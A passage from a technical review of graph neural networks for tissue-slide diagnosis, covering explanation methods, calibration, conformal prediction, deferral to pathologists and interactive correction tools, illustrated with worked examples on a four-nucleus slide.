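Jaume and colleagues average the result over all rounds. The four-nucleus slide has only one round and its score is a plain mean, so every gradient is 1/4. The importances are 0.21 for A, 0.16 for B, 0.09 for C and 0.04 for D. Nearly three quarters of C's importance comes from B, through message passing.

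Graph attention networks calculate a weight for each neighbour, which can be shown to a pathologist without extra computation but has limits as an explanation. Ying and colleagues object that a model uses the same weights for predictions about every node, although an edge may matter for one prediction and not for another. If the model passes messages in several rounds, it is also unclear which round's weights to show. A weight also doesn't describe the content of the message, and a neighbour with an uninformative description may contribute very little even if its weight is large.

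Concept methods explain a model's general behavior as well as single cases. *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* clusters the node descriptions from the last round of message passing, on the assumption that nodes in the same cluster represent the same pattern, or concept. A second network then learns a logical rule that links concepts to diagnoses. For one breast image, the rule was that the cancer was invasive because concepts 8 and 79 were present. The researchers looked at typical cells from each cluster and interpreted concept 8 as dividing cells and concept 79 as nuclei with a complex internal structure.

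This could help a pathologist, because a cluster that mixed dividing cells with dying ones, for example, would reveal an error likely to recur on many slides. But the number of clusters is hard to choose. The second network reached 82% accuracy with 256 concepts and at most about 74% with four, but the clusters became less distinct as their number grew, and someone would have to name all 256. The rule also describes the second network, which may not reach its predictions the way the graph model does. *Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* proposes having experts name and check the concepts as a next step. It also warns that explanations of single cases are open to confirmation bias, because users have to work out what the highlighted parts have in common.

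### How a convincing highlight can accompany a wrong diagnosis

Suppose A and B on the four-nucleus slide are tumour cells, but the detection program misses B, so the model wrongly reports the slide as negative. The pathologist asks for an explanation with two nuclei. The three detected nuclei form three possible pairs.

| Nuclei kept | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.15 | Negative |
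| A and D | 0.50 | Positive |
| A and C | 0.55 | Positive |

GNNExplainer highlights C and D. The highlight is plausible, because both are ordinary nuclei, which are a good reason to call a slide negative. It is also faithful, because C and D did pull the score below the threshold. But the diagnosis is wrong, and GNNExplainer highlights neither tumour cell. It leaves out A because A counts against the result, and B because B never entered the graph. GraphGrad-CAM has a similar weakness, since it assigns zero importance to any node that counts against the predicted class.

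If B is a harmless cell that just looks dark, the model wrongly reports the slide as positive, and GNNExplainer highlights A and B. A pathologist who examines B closely has a fair chance of recognising the mistake. Such explanations may therefore be better at exposing false positives than missed cancers, which are usually more dangerous.

The original GNNExplainer has an option that could reduce the problem. Ying and colleagues note that a user can replace the predicted class with another and ask what would lead the model to predict that class instead. On the slide with the missing nucleus, asking for "positive" would highlight A, the strongest evidence against the model's answer, but it still could not show B.

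### The 2020 comparison on breast tissue

Jaume and colleagues were the first to compare several explanation methods on cell graphs in terms that pathologists use. They used 4,391 regions from 325 breast slides in the BRACS collection, which three pathologists had labelled by consensus. A graph neural network classified the regions as benign, atypical or malignant, with a weighted F1 score of 74.2 out of 100 on the test set.

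To compare the methods, the researchers assumed that a good explanation highlights nuclei that look different from one diagnosis to another. For each region, they took the 5 to 50 nuclei that a method ranked as most important and measured their size, shape, variation in shape, density and chromatin texture. They then compared each feature's distribution between two diagnoses using the Wasserstein distance, which is the work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. They rated an explanation as better when this *class separability* was greater.

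For a second measure, three pathologists ranked the five features by their relevance to telling each pair of diagnoses apart. The researchers correlated these rankings with each feature's separability. Both measures give double weight to benign versus malignant, because confusing those two is the most serious error. With this weighting, the highest possible agreement is 4.

| Method | Highest separability of any feature | Average separability | Agreement with pathologists |
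|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 19.22 | 9.03 | 1.08 |
| GraphGrad-CAM++ | 13.51 | 8.43 | 1.74 |
| GraphGrad-CAM | 13.42 | 8.37 | 1.71 |
| GraphLRP | 8.53 | 6.03 | −1.36 |
| Randomly chosen nuclei | 4.65 | 4.00 | −1.17 |

GraphGrad-CAM++ is a variant of GraphGrad-CAM that also weights the gradients by node. GraphLRP works backwards from the output and divides it among the nodes that contributed. GNNExplainer separated the diagnoses best, but GraphGrad-CAM and GraphGrad-CAM++ matched the pathologists' judgments more closely. GraphLRP matched them no better than a random choice of nuclei.

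The pathologists ranked features such as nuclear size in general, independently of the explanations, so the experiment tested a form of plausibility. Separability does not establish faithfulness either, because a program that highlighted the largest nuclei in malignant regions and the smallest in benign ones would score well without using any information about how the model works.

The results for individual pairs of diagnoses are less encouraging for error detection. For benign versus malignant and atypical versus malignant, the explanations' correlation with the pathologists' rankings was between 0.36 and 0.59 for GNNExplainer and the two gradient methods. For benign versus atypical, it was about zero. The model's accuracy was also lowest for that pair, at 77%, compared with 80% and 90% for the others. Each correlation is based on only five features, so this is weak evidence that explanations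 may make least sense to pathologists in the cases where the model is most often wrong.

### What newer studies tested with experts

HiGATE, by Dad and colleagues, is the most extensively tested of the recent graph models described here. It combines several explanation methods. Its main importance scores come from Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients as each node's description changes from all zeros to its actual values. The resulting overlay shows important cells and regions together.

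To test faithfulness, the researchers removed nodes and measured how closely the loss of accuracy followed the importance scores. In a separate reader study, five pathologists saw 150 patches, 50 from each of three collections, and rated the explanations from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Explanation | Correlation of importance with lost accuracy | Rating for diagnostic relevance | Rating for clinical trust |
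|---|---|---|---|
| HiGATE | 0.82 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| HACT-Net (the hierarchical model of Pati and colleagues) | Not reported | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.47 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.51 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Random | 0.19 | Not rated | Not rated |

HiGATE did best on both measures. Together with the earlier scrambling test, the correlation is good evidence that the highlighted nodes affect the model's predictions. But removing nodes leaves holes that make the graph unlike those the model trained on, so the holes themselves may cause some of the loss.

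Which explanation method is best depends on the measure. Pathologists rated GNNExplainer lowest, although it was about as faithful as Grad-CAM and had separated the diagnoses best in the comparison by Jaume and colleagues.

The trust ratings are the hardest to interpret. More trust helps only when the model's output is right, and the study does not report separate ratings for patches that the model misclassified. An explanation that looked equally convincing whether the model was right or wrong would have received high ratings and made oversight worse. Dad and colleagues leave interactive use, in which pathologists could ask about particular cells or structures, to future work.

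Gallagher-Syed, Senior and colleagues (2025), in *BioX-CPath*, compared their model's explanations with published biology instead of asking pathologists. Their graph joins patches from a patient's differently stained slides, which include the usual pink and blue slide and others that mark immune cells, such as B cells or plasma cells. The model was 90% accurate on 607 slides from 153 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. It was 84% accurate on 347 slides from 93 patients with either Sjögren's disease, an autoimmune disease of the glands that make tears and saliva, or dryness from other causes.

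BioX-CPath scores each stain by adding up the attention on all patches with that stain. It also measures how concentrated that attention is and how strongly the model links one stain to another, and a heatmap shows the important patches on each slide. Gallagher-Syed and colleagues report that these results fit what is known about arthritis and Sjögren's disease. The fit is looser than it sounds, because they explain low attention to the plasma cell stain differently in each disease. In the arthritis subtype with few immune cells, they attribute it to the scarcity of plasma cells. In Sjögren's disease, they suggest that the organisation of plasma cells matters more than their number. Both explanations are reasonable, but a low score that can be explained either way does little to help a pathologist find a mistake.

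The Sjögren slides also show how a pathologist could mistake a model's shortcut for a biological finding. One stain, CD21, marks a network of cells found in organised immune tissue. The laboratory made this slide only when the B-cell stain had already shown clusters of B cells in a suspected case of Sjögren's disease, so the existence of a CD21 slide was itself a clue to the diagnosis. There is no evidence that the model used this shortcut, but its attention to CD21 would look equally sensible if it had.

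Weers, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Histopathology*, tried to make explanations more specific. Each node in their graph is a tissue region with natural borders, described by 191 measurements that include the density and size of six types of nuclei. Integrated Gradients shows which regions and which measurements influenced the result. A pathologist can do more with "high density of dead nuclei in this region" than with a red patch on a heatmap.

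Their examples nevertheless illustrate why a sensible explanation is weak evidence of a correct result. The model predicted the *stage* of breast cancer, which describes how far the cancer has spread. Weers and colleagues argue that one explanation matches clinical practice because pathologists use the same features for *grading*, which describes how abnormal the tissue looks. The model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy for each stage, was 27%, compared with 25% for always naming the same one of four stages. It did better on AUC, with 0.67. In a second example, one of the most important measurements was the average size of nuclei that the software had not assigned a type. Weers and colleagues take this as a sign that their features are rich, but a pathologist might reasonably take it as a warning. The researchers plan a study with expert readers.

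### Tracing a diagnosis back to its evidence

The design of the interface may matter as much as the explanation method. An early example is xPath, which lets a pathologist trace an AI diagnosis step by step to the tissue behind it, although it is not a graph model. Gu, Liang and colleagues interviewed four experienced pathologists and then built xPath for grading meningiomas (tumours of the membranes around the brain), as they describe in *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2022).

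The screen first shows a suggested grade, with an arrow pointing to the criterion that decided it, such as the number of dividing cells. The pathologist can open that criterion to see its score and the findings behind it, then select a finding to see it on the slide with the surrounding tissue. If some of the "dividing cells" turn out to be something else, the pathologist can revise the suggested grade. The system gets from findings to grade using rules from a medical guideline, so the pathologist can check that step directly. A graph neural network gets from cells to a result through message passing and pooling, and a list of important cells does not give the pathologist a rule to check.

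Twelve medical professionals from three US centres, most of them senior residents, tested xPath. They graded 17 of 20 cases correctly with xPath (85%) and 7 of 12 with an ordinary slide viewer (58%). They reported less effort with xPath, and all of them preferred it, nine "totally". The accuracy result is promising but is based on very few cases. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the two interfaces were equally accurate.

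The comparison also does not show whether the explanations helped. The ordinary viewer had no AI, so the improvement could have come from the suggested grade, the traceable evidence or both. Separating their effects would require a third group who saw the suggestion without the evidence. The overall score does not show how often users caught a wrong suggestion.

### Where explanations have exposed errors

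The clearest success comes from developers working with image networks. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020) trained CNNs to recognise tumour tissue from skin, breast and lung, and made heatmaps that show evidence for cancer in red and evidence against it in blue. They examined several kinds of bias. In one experiment they added a small artificial flaw to the images of one class, which the network could use as a shortcut, and the heatmaps revealed the flaw even on a single image. In another they left dead tissue out of the training data, and the heatmaps showed where the network misjudged it. Reducing a bias in the labels raised the AUC by about 5%, although the researchers describe this as a trend.

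A graph model's developers could use heatmaps in the same way before release, when they have time to look for patterns across many slides and can retrain the model. A pathologist reading one case has a harder task than the researchers, who knew which flaw they had planted, because the pathologist does not know whether there is an error. Showing evidence both for and against a result, as these heatmaps do, would at least avoid hiding nucleus A in the example above. But better displays may not be enough, since Meyer and colleagues found that explanations did not change accuracy.

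## Can a graph model signal that it may be wrong?

An explanation shows what influenced a result, but not whether the pathologist should doubt it. Most classifiers calculate a probability for each possible diagnosis, and the largest is the model's *confidence*. If errors reliably came with low confidence, pathologists could concentrate on the low-confidence slides. Most of the evidence on whether errors follow this pattern comes from other kinds of pathology AI, and only a few studies cover graph models.

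### When 90% confidence means 90% correct

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on about 90% of the slides to which it gives 90% confidence. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort cases into bins by confidence, compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\big|$$

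Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on 200 slides but is right on 160 (80%), and gives 60% confidence on another 100 and is right on 60. The gaps are 10 and 0 percentage points, and the ECE is 6.7 points because the first bin has twice as many slides. *PathoJev* (2026), which describes a model that answers questions about pathology images, reports ECEs of 14.0 and 18.1 points on two collections of tissue regions.

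Calibration can also get worse when a model is used at a new hospital. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) tested a statistical method that averages over many plausible versions of a classifier. On lymph node images, it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 88% compared with other methods, with the largest improvements on test images from a different hospital.

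Calibration is measured over groups of slides, so even a perfectly calibrated model may not show which individual results are likely to be wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence has an expected calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help the pathologist choose which slides to check. To be useful for that choice, confidence must be lower for wrong results than for right ones.

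### Comparing many versions of a model

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to change the model slightly and see whether the result changes. Many networks train with *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of their internal numbers. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and repeat each prediction many times. *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels*, a study of other medical images, repeated each prediction 50 times and used the spread of the results as the uncertainty. *Slideflow*, a software toolkit for pathology, discards uncertain patches first and then uncertain slides. An *ensemble* consists of several separately trained models, and its uncertainty is how much they disagree.

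Graph models have a further option called DropEdge, which removes random edges. On the four-nucleus slide, removing one edge at a time gives these values after a round of message passing:

| Edge removed | A | B | C | D | Slide score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| A–B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| B–C | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| C–D | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.52 |

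The slide's score stays above the 0.45 threshold every time, so the positive result looks stable. B and C change most because they lie where suspicious nuclei meet ordinary ones.

When the detection program misses tumour cell B, the slide score is 0.40 with or without the one remaining edge, so this false negative looks even more certain than the correct positive did. An ensemble of GNNs would not help if they all received the same faulty graph.

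Image models have a similar problem if they share a description of the slide. *When Foundation Models Disagree* (2026) notes that a classifier can give consistent but overconfident results when its foundation model describes the slide poorly. Across seven tasks, comparing classifiers that use different foundation models improved calibration and separated errors from correct results better than the best single foundation model did. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) likewise found that an ensemble still detected likely errors on slides from a different group of patients, where a single model's uncertainty may not be enough to detect them. The equivalent for a graph model would be to vary the nucleus detector as well as the GNN.

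### Removing uncertain nodes

*Topological Feature Extraction and Visualization of Whole Slide Images* (Levy, Haudenschild and colleagues, 2021) used uncertainty to change a graph model's output automatically. The study used 172 colon slides and 84 lymph node slides from 36 patients. Each node in the graph was a patch of a slide, and a GNN labelled its tissue type, such as fat, muscle or cancer.

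The model labels each patch many times with dropout and DropEdge left on. The software then deletes the labels of the most uncertain patches and replaces them with labels spread from the remaining patches. On the colon slides, this raised the F1 score from 0.81 to 0.83 out of 1.

The gain is small, and part of it may come from the reference labels. A pathologist had outlined the tissue types coarsely, often ignoring small veins and pockets of inflammation, so a smoother map can match the outlines better without matching the tissue itself any better. Levy and colleagues nevertheless report that refining the map and inspecting the uncertain regions corrected some of the problems caused by the coarse outlines.

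Like message passing, spreading labels can erase a small finding. For example, it can relabel an uncertain patch containing a tiny tumour deposit as fat because the tissue around it is fat. Showing the uncertain patches to a pathologist before filling in their labels would reduce this risk but would add work.

### Slides unlike the training data

A classifier trained on two types of lung cancer has to divide its probability between those two, even if the slide shows healthy lung or a third kind of tumour. According to *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, a paper on tumour classifiers that use chemical marks on DNA, a tumour type missing from the training data may still get a high-confidence prediction.

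*Out-of-distribution detection* is meant to catch such cases by measuring how much a slide differs from the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) lists the Mahalanobis distance among such measures. This is the distance from the centre of the training data, adjusted for how widely the data vary in each direction. Sáez-Maldonado, García and colleagues (2025), in *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection*, instead use a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data. The aim is to detect unfamiliar tissue and artefacts so that software can flag the slide for a quality check.

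These methods also reject some valid slides. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRUECAM, a system that can be added to models that distinguish the two main types of lung cancer. With a conventional image network, it rejected 13.1% of valid slides when set to detect 98% of out-of-scope ones. Foundation models separated the two groups better, with AUCs of 0.983 and 0.993, compared with 0.960 for the conventional network. Zhang and colleagues warn that a threshold that works in testing may not work for unexpected slides in practice.

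Developers of a graph model could add simple checks, such as whether a slide has far fewer nuclei or much longer edges than the training slides. These checks might reveal that the nucleus detector fails on a new stain, but not that it missed one nucleus.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single diagnosis with a set of possible diagnoses, and limits how often the set leaves out the true one. It works with any classifier, including a GNN. With 99 calibration slides and a 5% error target, the steps are:

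1. Developers set aside 99 slides that have known diagnoses and that the model did not train on.
2. They give each slide a *nonconformity score*, commonly one minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model fitted the slide badly.
3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 95th as the cut-off.
4. For a new slide, the software calculates a score for every possible diagnosis. Each diagnosis that scores at or below the cut-off enters the *prediction set*.
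5. If the set contains one diagnosis, that is the model's answer. If it contains two or more, or none, the slide goes to a pathologist.

For $n$ calibration slides and an error target $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.95 \rceil = 95$$

The brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the 95th smallest score is 0.80 and a new prostate biopsy gets these probabilities:

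| Diagnosis | Probability | Nonconformity score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.03 | 0.97 | No |
| Grade 1 | 0.07 | 0.93 | No |
| Grade 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Grade 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Grade 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

The set contains grades 2 and 3, so the pathologist has to decide. Without conformal prediction, the model would simply have reported grade 2.

The true diagnosis of the new slide also has a score, although nobody knows yet which one it is. If the new slide is like the calibration slides, this score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. It has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, and therefore at or below the cut-off. This gives the guarantee

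$$P\big(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $X_{\text{new}}$ is the slide, $Y_{\text{new}}$ its true diagnosis and $C$ the prediction set. The share of sets that contain the true diagnosis is called *coverage*. The argument doesn't require calibrated probabilities or even a good model, but a poor model will produce larger sets and send more slides to the pathologist.

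The 95% guarantee holds on average over many slides, not for each patient. If 10% of slides show a rare cancer, the sets could leave out the true diagnosis for half of those slides and none of the others, and coverage would still be 95%. Developers can set a separate cut-off for each diagnosis, which protects rare diagnoses but not unusual forms of a common one.

The 5% limit also does not apply to the slides on which the model gives a single answer. When there are only two possible diagnoses, a set that contains both cannot be wrong, so all the errors fall on the other slides. If 1,000 slides produce 50 errors and 200 sets with both diagnoses, the error rate on the other 800 is 6.25%. Zhang and colleagues saw this effect in one test, where the error rate among patients with a single answer was 1.9%, against a target of 1%.

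### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee requires the calibration slides and new slides to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the cases is equally probable. A new scanner, a new laboratory or a different mix of patients can break this condition, because the later slides then differ systematically from the earlier ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested a severe case in which half of the slides were out of scope. Coverage fell to 47.7%, against a target of 95%, but rose to 93.1% when they first removed the slides their detector flagged as out of scope.

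*A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* reports a less obvious failure, using molecular data on pancreatic tumours instead of slides. On patients from a different collection, none of four conformal methods got much above 85% coverage, again with a target of 95%. The best method gave a single answer for every patient, so about 15% of patients got a wrong result with no warning.

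### What graphs change

A graph model can make predictions about whole slides or single nodes, and the conformal prediction guarantee is easier to justify for slides. *On the Temperature of Bayesian Graph Neural Networks for Conformal Prediction* (2023) explains that exchangeability, which the guarantee requires, is easily met when each case is a separate graph drawn independently from the same source. Slides from one patient are not independent, so it is safer to calibrate with one slide per patient or to treat the patient as the case.

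Nodes on the same slide depend on each other because they share a stain and a scanner and because message passing mixes their descriptions. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Uncertainty Quantification over Graph with Conformalized Graph Neural Networks* that the guarantee can still hold under two conditions. The calibration and test nodes must be a random split of nodes from the same graph, and the scores must not depend on the order in which the software lists those nodes. Most GNNs meet the second condition.

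This would suit a pathologist who labels a random sample of nuclei on a slide and lets the model label the rest. It does not cover the more common case, where developers calibrate on nuclei from old slides and then use the model on new ones. A million nuclei from 20 slides also provide much less evidence about new slides than a million independent samples would, because one unusual stain affects thousands of nuclei at once.

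Huang and colleagues also train a second GNN to make the sets smaller, using the fact that linked nodes tend to have similar uncertainty. Across 15 datasets from outside pathology, this second GNN shrank the sets by up to 74% while keeping the target coverage.

Other methods relax the conditions. *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification* (2022) weights calibration nodes by how many edges separate them from the test node. It recommends this weighting only for large networks in which linked nodes usually share a label, an assumption that fails for an isolated tumour cell. *Conformal Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) handles growing graphs by recalculating the scores as nodes arrive, but acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a real graph meets the conditions.

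### How many errors does flagging catch?

*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) was the first large test of conformal prediction on biopsies. It used an ensemble of CNNs, not a graph model, trained on 6,951 prostate biopsies and calibrated on another 837. The error target was 0.1%, with separate cut-offs for benign tissue and cancer.

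On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, the AI alone made 14 errors, ten of them missed cancers. With conformal prediction, it flagged 175 biopsies (22%) for a pathologist and made one error on the rest, a missed cancer. The pathologist would read about 13 extra biopsies for each error avoided, assuming they diagnose the flagged biopsies correctly.

Olsson and colleagues also collected 179 biopsies with rare tissue patterns, such as harmless glands that resemble cancer. Errors fell from 44 to 3, but the system flagged 143 biopsies (80%). It flagged nearly all of the benign look-alikes, classified two as cancer, and cleared none. This is safe, but in effect the pathologist diagnoses these cases without help.

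Grading was harder. With a 20% error target, the sets of possible grades left out the reference grade in 18% of the cancers, and only 37% had a set containing just the correct grade. Some of this uncertainty reflects disagreement among pathologists. On another 87 biopsies, the sets included 83% of the individual grades given by a panel of 23 specialists.

The guarantee did not hold when the scanner changed. Olsson and colleagues scanned 449 slides on two machines, trained the AI on images from one and tested it on images from the other. Errors exceeded every target level they tried, and the same happened with slides from two other laboratories. But a statistical comparison with the calibration data could detect the problem from as few as 10 slides from one laboratory, 12 from the other and 49 from the new scanner. A hospital could run such a test before relying on the system.

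Zhang and colleagues more recently reported results of a similar scale for lung cancer. With a 5% target, TRUECAM passed about 15 patients to pathologists and reduced misclassified patients from 14 to fewer than 4. Some of the improvement came from a better classifier and from removing uninformative patches, not from flagging. Like Olsson and colleagues, they did not test how pathologists handled the flagged cases.

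*Enhancing WSI image classification with graph convolutional neural networks* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether a graph model can signal that it may be wrong. Its GNN classifies spinal infections as tuberculosis, brucellosis or infection with pus-forming bacteria. Monte Carlo dropout lowered the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.2 to 4.1 percentage points. The researchers then set aside the 20% of test slides with the greatest uncertainty, where the error rate was 21.4%, compared with 7.2% on the rest.

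The model was therefore wrong more often on flagged slides, but the larger unflagged group still contained more errors. Out of 100 slides, the 20 flagged would contain about four errors and the other 80 about six. These numbers are rough because the test set had only about 63 slides, and Liu and colleagues also report 93.5% accuracy on the retained slides, which would mean about five errors in 80 slides.

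| Test | Flagged | Errors without flagging | Errors avoided or flagged | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues, ordinary biopsies | 175 of 794 | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| Olsson and colleagues, rare tissue | 143 of 179 | 44 | 41 | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, lung cancer | About 15 patients | 14 | More than 10 | Fewer than 4 |
| Liu and colleagues, spinal infection (graph model) | 20 per 100 slides | About 10 per 100 | About 4 per 100 | About 6 per 100 |

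The graph model looks worst, but the diseases, error targets and shares of flagged cases all differ, so we can't conclude that graphs are the cause.

A prediction set can also mislead a pathologist. Hagos, Suutala and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, compared sets from three image networks with four experts' labels for 438 small images from Pap smears. With a target error rate of 5%, the sets contained the experts' majority label in 89% to 98% of images, depending on the network and method, but exactly matched the full range of expert labels in only about a third. A pathologist should therefore not assume that every diagnosis in a set is a serious possibility.

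Hagos and colleagues also tested the three networks on images of bone marrow, which none of them had been trained on. The prediction sets grew for only one network, so conformal prediction is not a substitute for out-of-distribution detection.

### Deferral and the errors it leaves

*Deferral* means the model passes a case to a human instead of giving a result. The simplest rule defers every case below a confidence threshold. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes a more flexible version, in which a second model learns to choose between AI alone, a clinician alone and a clinician who sees the AI's output. The aim is to minimise errors and clinician time together. Whether the clinician should see the output depends partly on how clinicians respond to displayed confidence.

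Deferring more cases leaves fewer errors but creates more work. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) shows this trade-off as a curve of the error rate among the cases that the model keeps, at every possible share of cases kept. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) also divides the same errors by all cases:

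$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{kept and wrong}}{\text{kept}}, \qquad \text{generalised risk} = \frac{\text{kept and wrong}}{\text{all cases}}$$

Liu and colleagues' results give a selective risk of 7.2% and a generalised risk of about 5.8%. The generalised risk is more useful to a hospital because it is the share of all patients who would get a wrong result that nobody had checked.

Pathologists order extra stains when they are unsure whether a prostate biopsy contains cancer. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry* (2025) estimates how many of these stains AI could have made unnecessary by calling the slide benign. With a very cautious threshold of 0.01 on its cancer score, the AI missed no cancers and would have reduced staining by 44%, 42% and 21% in three groups of patients. At higher thresholds, it missed some cancers,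 although most of those slides contained only tiny, low-grade areas that pathologists, on a second look, considered suspicious but not definitely malignant.

No confidence threshold removes the errors a model makes with high confidence. When *PathoJev* kept only the most confident half of its answers to a set of questions about whole slides, about 7% of them were still wrong. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), which combined slides with molecular data, the prediction set left out the right answer in 13% to 28% of the cases where the model's top answer was wrong, depending on the task.

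If pathologists read only the deferred slides, they will never see these errors. Reading a random sample of the other slides would help, but it takes many slides to find a rare error. If the model is wrong on 1% of them, a pathologist has to read about 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. It would take about 1,850 at the rate in Olsson and colleagues' main test, which was one error in 619 unflagged biopsies.

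## How can a pathologist correct a graph model, and does one correction fix other errors?

A correction takes more work than an override, because the pathologist has to change a node, an edge or a label before the model recalculates. The extra work is worthwhile mainly if one correction also fixes errors the pathologist has not marked.

### What a pathologist can change

The possible corrections depend on what the nodes represent. A pathologist can relabel or delete a nucleus in a cell graph, a square in a patch graph, or a region in a tissue graph. The table shows the main corrections applied to the four-nucleus slide, which counts as positive if its score is above 0.45.

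| Correction | Example | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel a node | B is a harmless cell that looks dark, so its value drops from 0.8 to 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Remove an artefact | A speck of dirt next to D counts as a nucleus | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Add a missed node | The detection program missed B | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Cut an edge | B and C belong to different glands | 0.50 | 0.50 |
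| Add an edge | A and C belong to the same gland | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Confirm a region | A and B are tumour cells, as the model reported | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Save the case for retraining | Developers receive the slide and the right diagnosis | 0.50 | 0.50 until they release a new version |

Relabelling B, removing the dirt and adding the missed nucleus each change the diagnosis. Cutting the edge between B and C does not change the slide score but lowers C's value, which would matter to a pathologist who reads the overlay. Confirming a region has no effect because this simple model cannot use the information. In a model that spreads labels, a confirmed region can serve as an example for unchecked regions.

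Edges are the riskiest part of a graph to edit. A pathologist may delete the edge between two nuclei because they clearly lie in different glands. But if the model was trained on graphs that connect nuclei by distance, its training data contains many edges that cross gland borders. Deleting these edges makes the graph unlike the training data, so the model's score could become less reliable even though the graph makes more sense.

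Apart from its effect on the slide score, correcting a node in a GNN affects only the nodes that message passing can reach from it. If a slide contains 200 harmless dark cells like B, relabelling B does not correct the labels of the other 199. The correction would reach them only if the model linked nodes that look alike, wherever they are on the slide.

### Editing a graph in CLARUS

*CLARUS* (Metsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype platform on which an expert can edit a graph and see the GNN's new prediction. Each graph is a patient's network of genes or proteins, with edges representing the interactions between them, and does not come from tissue images. One task is to distinguish a common kidney cancer from other cancers, according to the survey *Explainable AI Methods for Multi-Omics Analysis* (2024).

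The user chooses a dataset, and the platform displays a patient's network with relevance scores from methods such as GNNExplainer. The user can delete or add nodes and edges, and the GNN then either makes a new prediction from the edited network or retrains on the edited data.

Several limits of CLARUS would matter for tissue graphs. According to its website, users cannot change a node's values after adding it, and the survey lists editing node and edge features as a possible improvement. A user could therefore delete nucleus B but might not be able to lower its value from 0.8 to 0.2. The platform also offers preselected datasets and supports only graphs with one kind of node, which rules out a hierarchical graph of cells and tissue regions.

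Metsch and colleagues intend the edits as counterfactual questions, such as whether the model would still predict kidney cancer without a certain protein. Testing the model this way is different from correcting a mistake. A pathologist might temporarily delete a real tumour nucleus to see how much the result depends on it, but leaving it out would make the graph inaccurate, and retraining on that graph would teach the model something false about the tissue. Software for pathologists would need to keep these experiments separate from corrections and discourage users from repeatedly editing a graph to get the diagnosis they already had in mind.

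The abstract of the CLARUS paper reports no test with pathologists. The platform shows that graph editing with immediate recalculation is technically possible, but not that it makes a tissue diagnosis more accurate.

### How HistoCRF spreads a correction

*Conditional Random Fields for Interactive Refinement of Histopathological Predictions* (Godelaine, Zanella and colleagues, 2026) presents HistoCRF, a graph model that does spread corrections to similar tissue. HistoCRF labels the tissue type of each patch using a conditional random field (CRF), a probabilistic model that chooses the labels of all nodes together. It needs no training of its own.

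HistoCRF starts from the predictions of CONCH, a foundation model trained on tissue images with matching text. CONCH can compare a patch with a written description such as "a histology image of [class]". These predictions are called *zero-shot* because CONCH has seen no labelled examples from the task.

HistoCRF gives every possible set of labels a total cost and looks for a set with a low one. Write $y_v$ for the label of patch $v$. The cost is

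$$f(y) = \sum_{v} \phi_v(y_v) + \alpha \sum_{v}\sum_{w \in N_v} \phi_{vw}(y_v, y_w) + \beta \sum_{v \in \mathcal{A}}\sum_{w \in M_v} \psi_{vw}(y_v, y_w)$$

The first sum contains the *unary* terms, which depend on one patch each. With $f_v$ for CONCH's description of the patch and $t_l$ for its description of the text for class $l$, the unary term is

$$\phi_v(l) = -\log\big(\text{softmax}_l\, \cos(f_v, t_l)\big)$$

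Softmax turns the similarities into probabilities, so a class that matches the patch well has a low cost.

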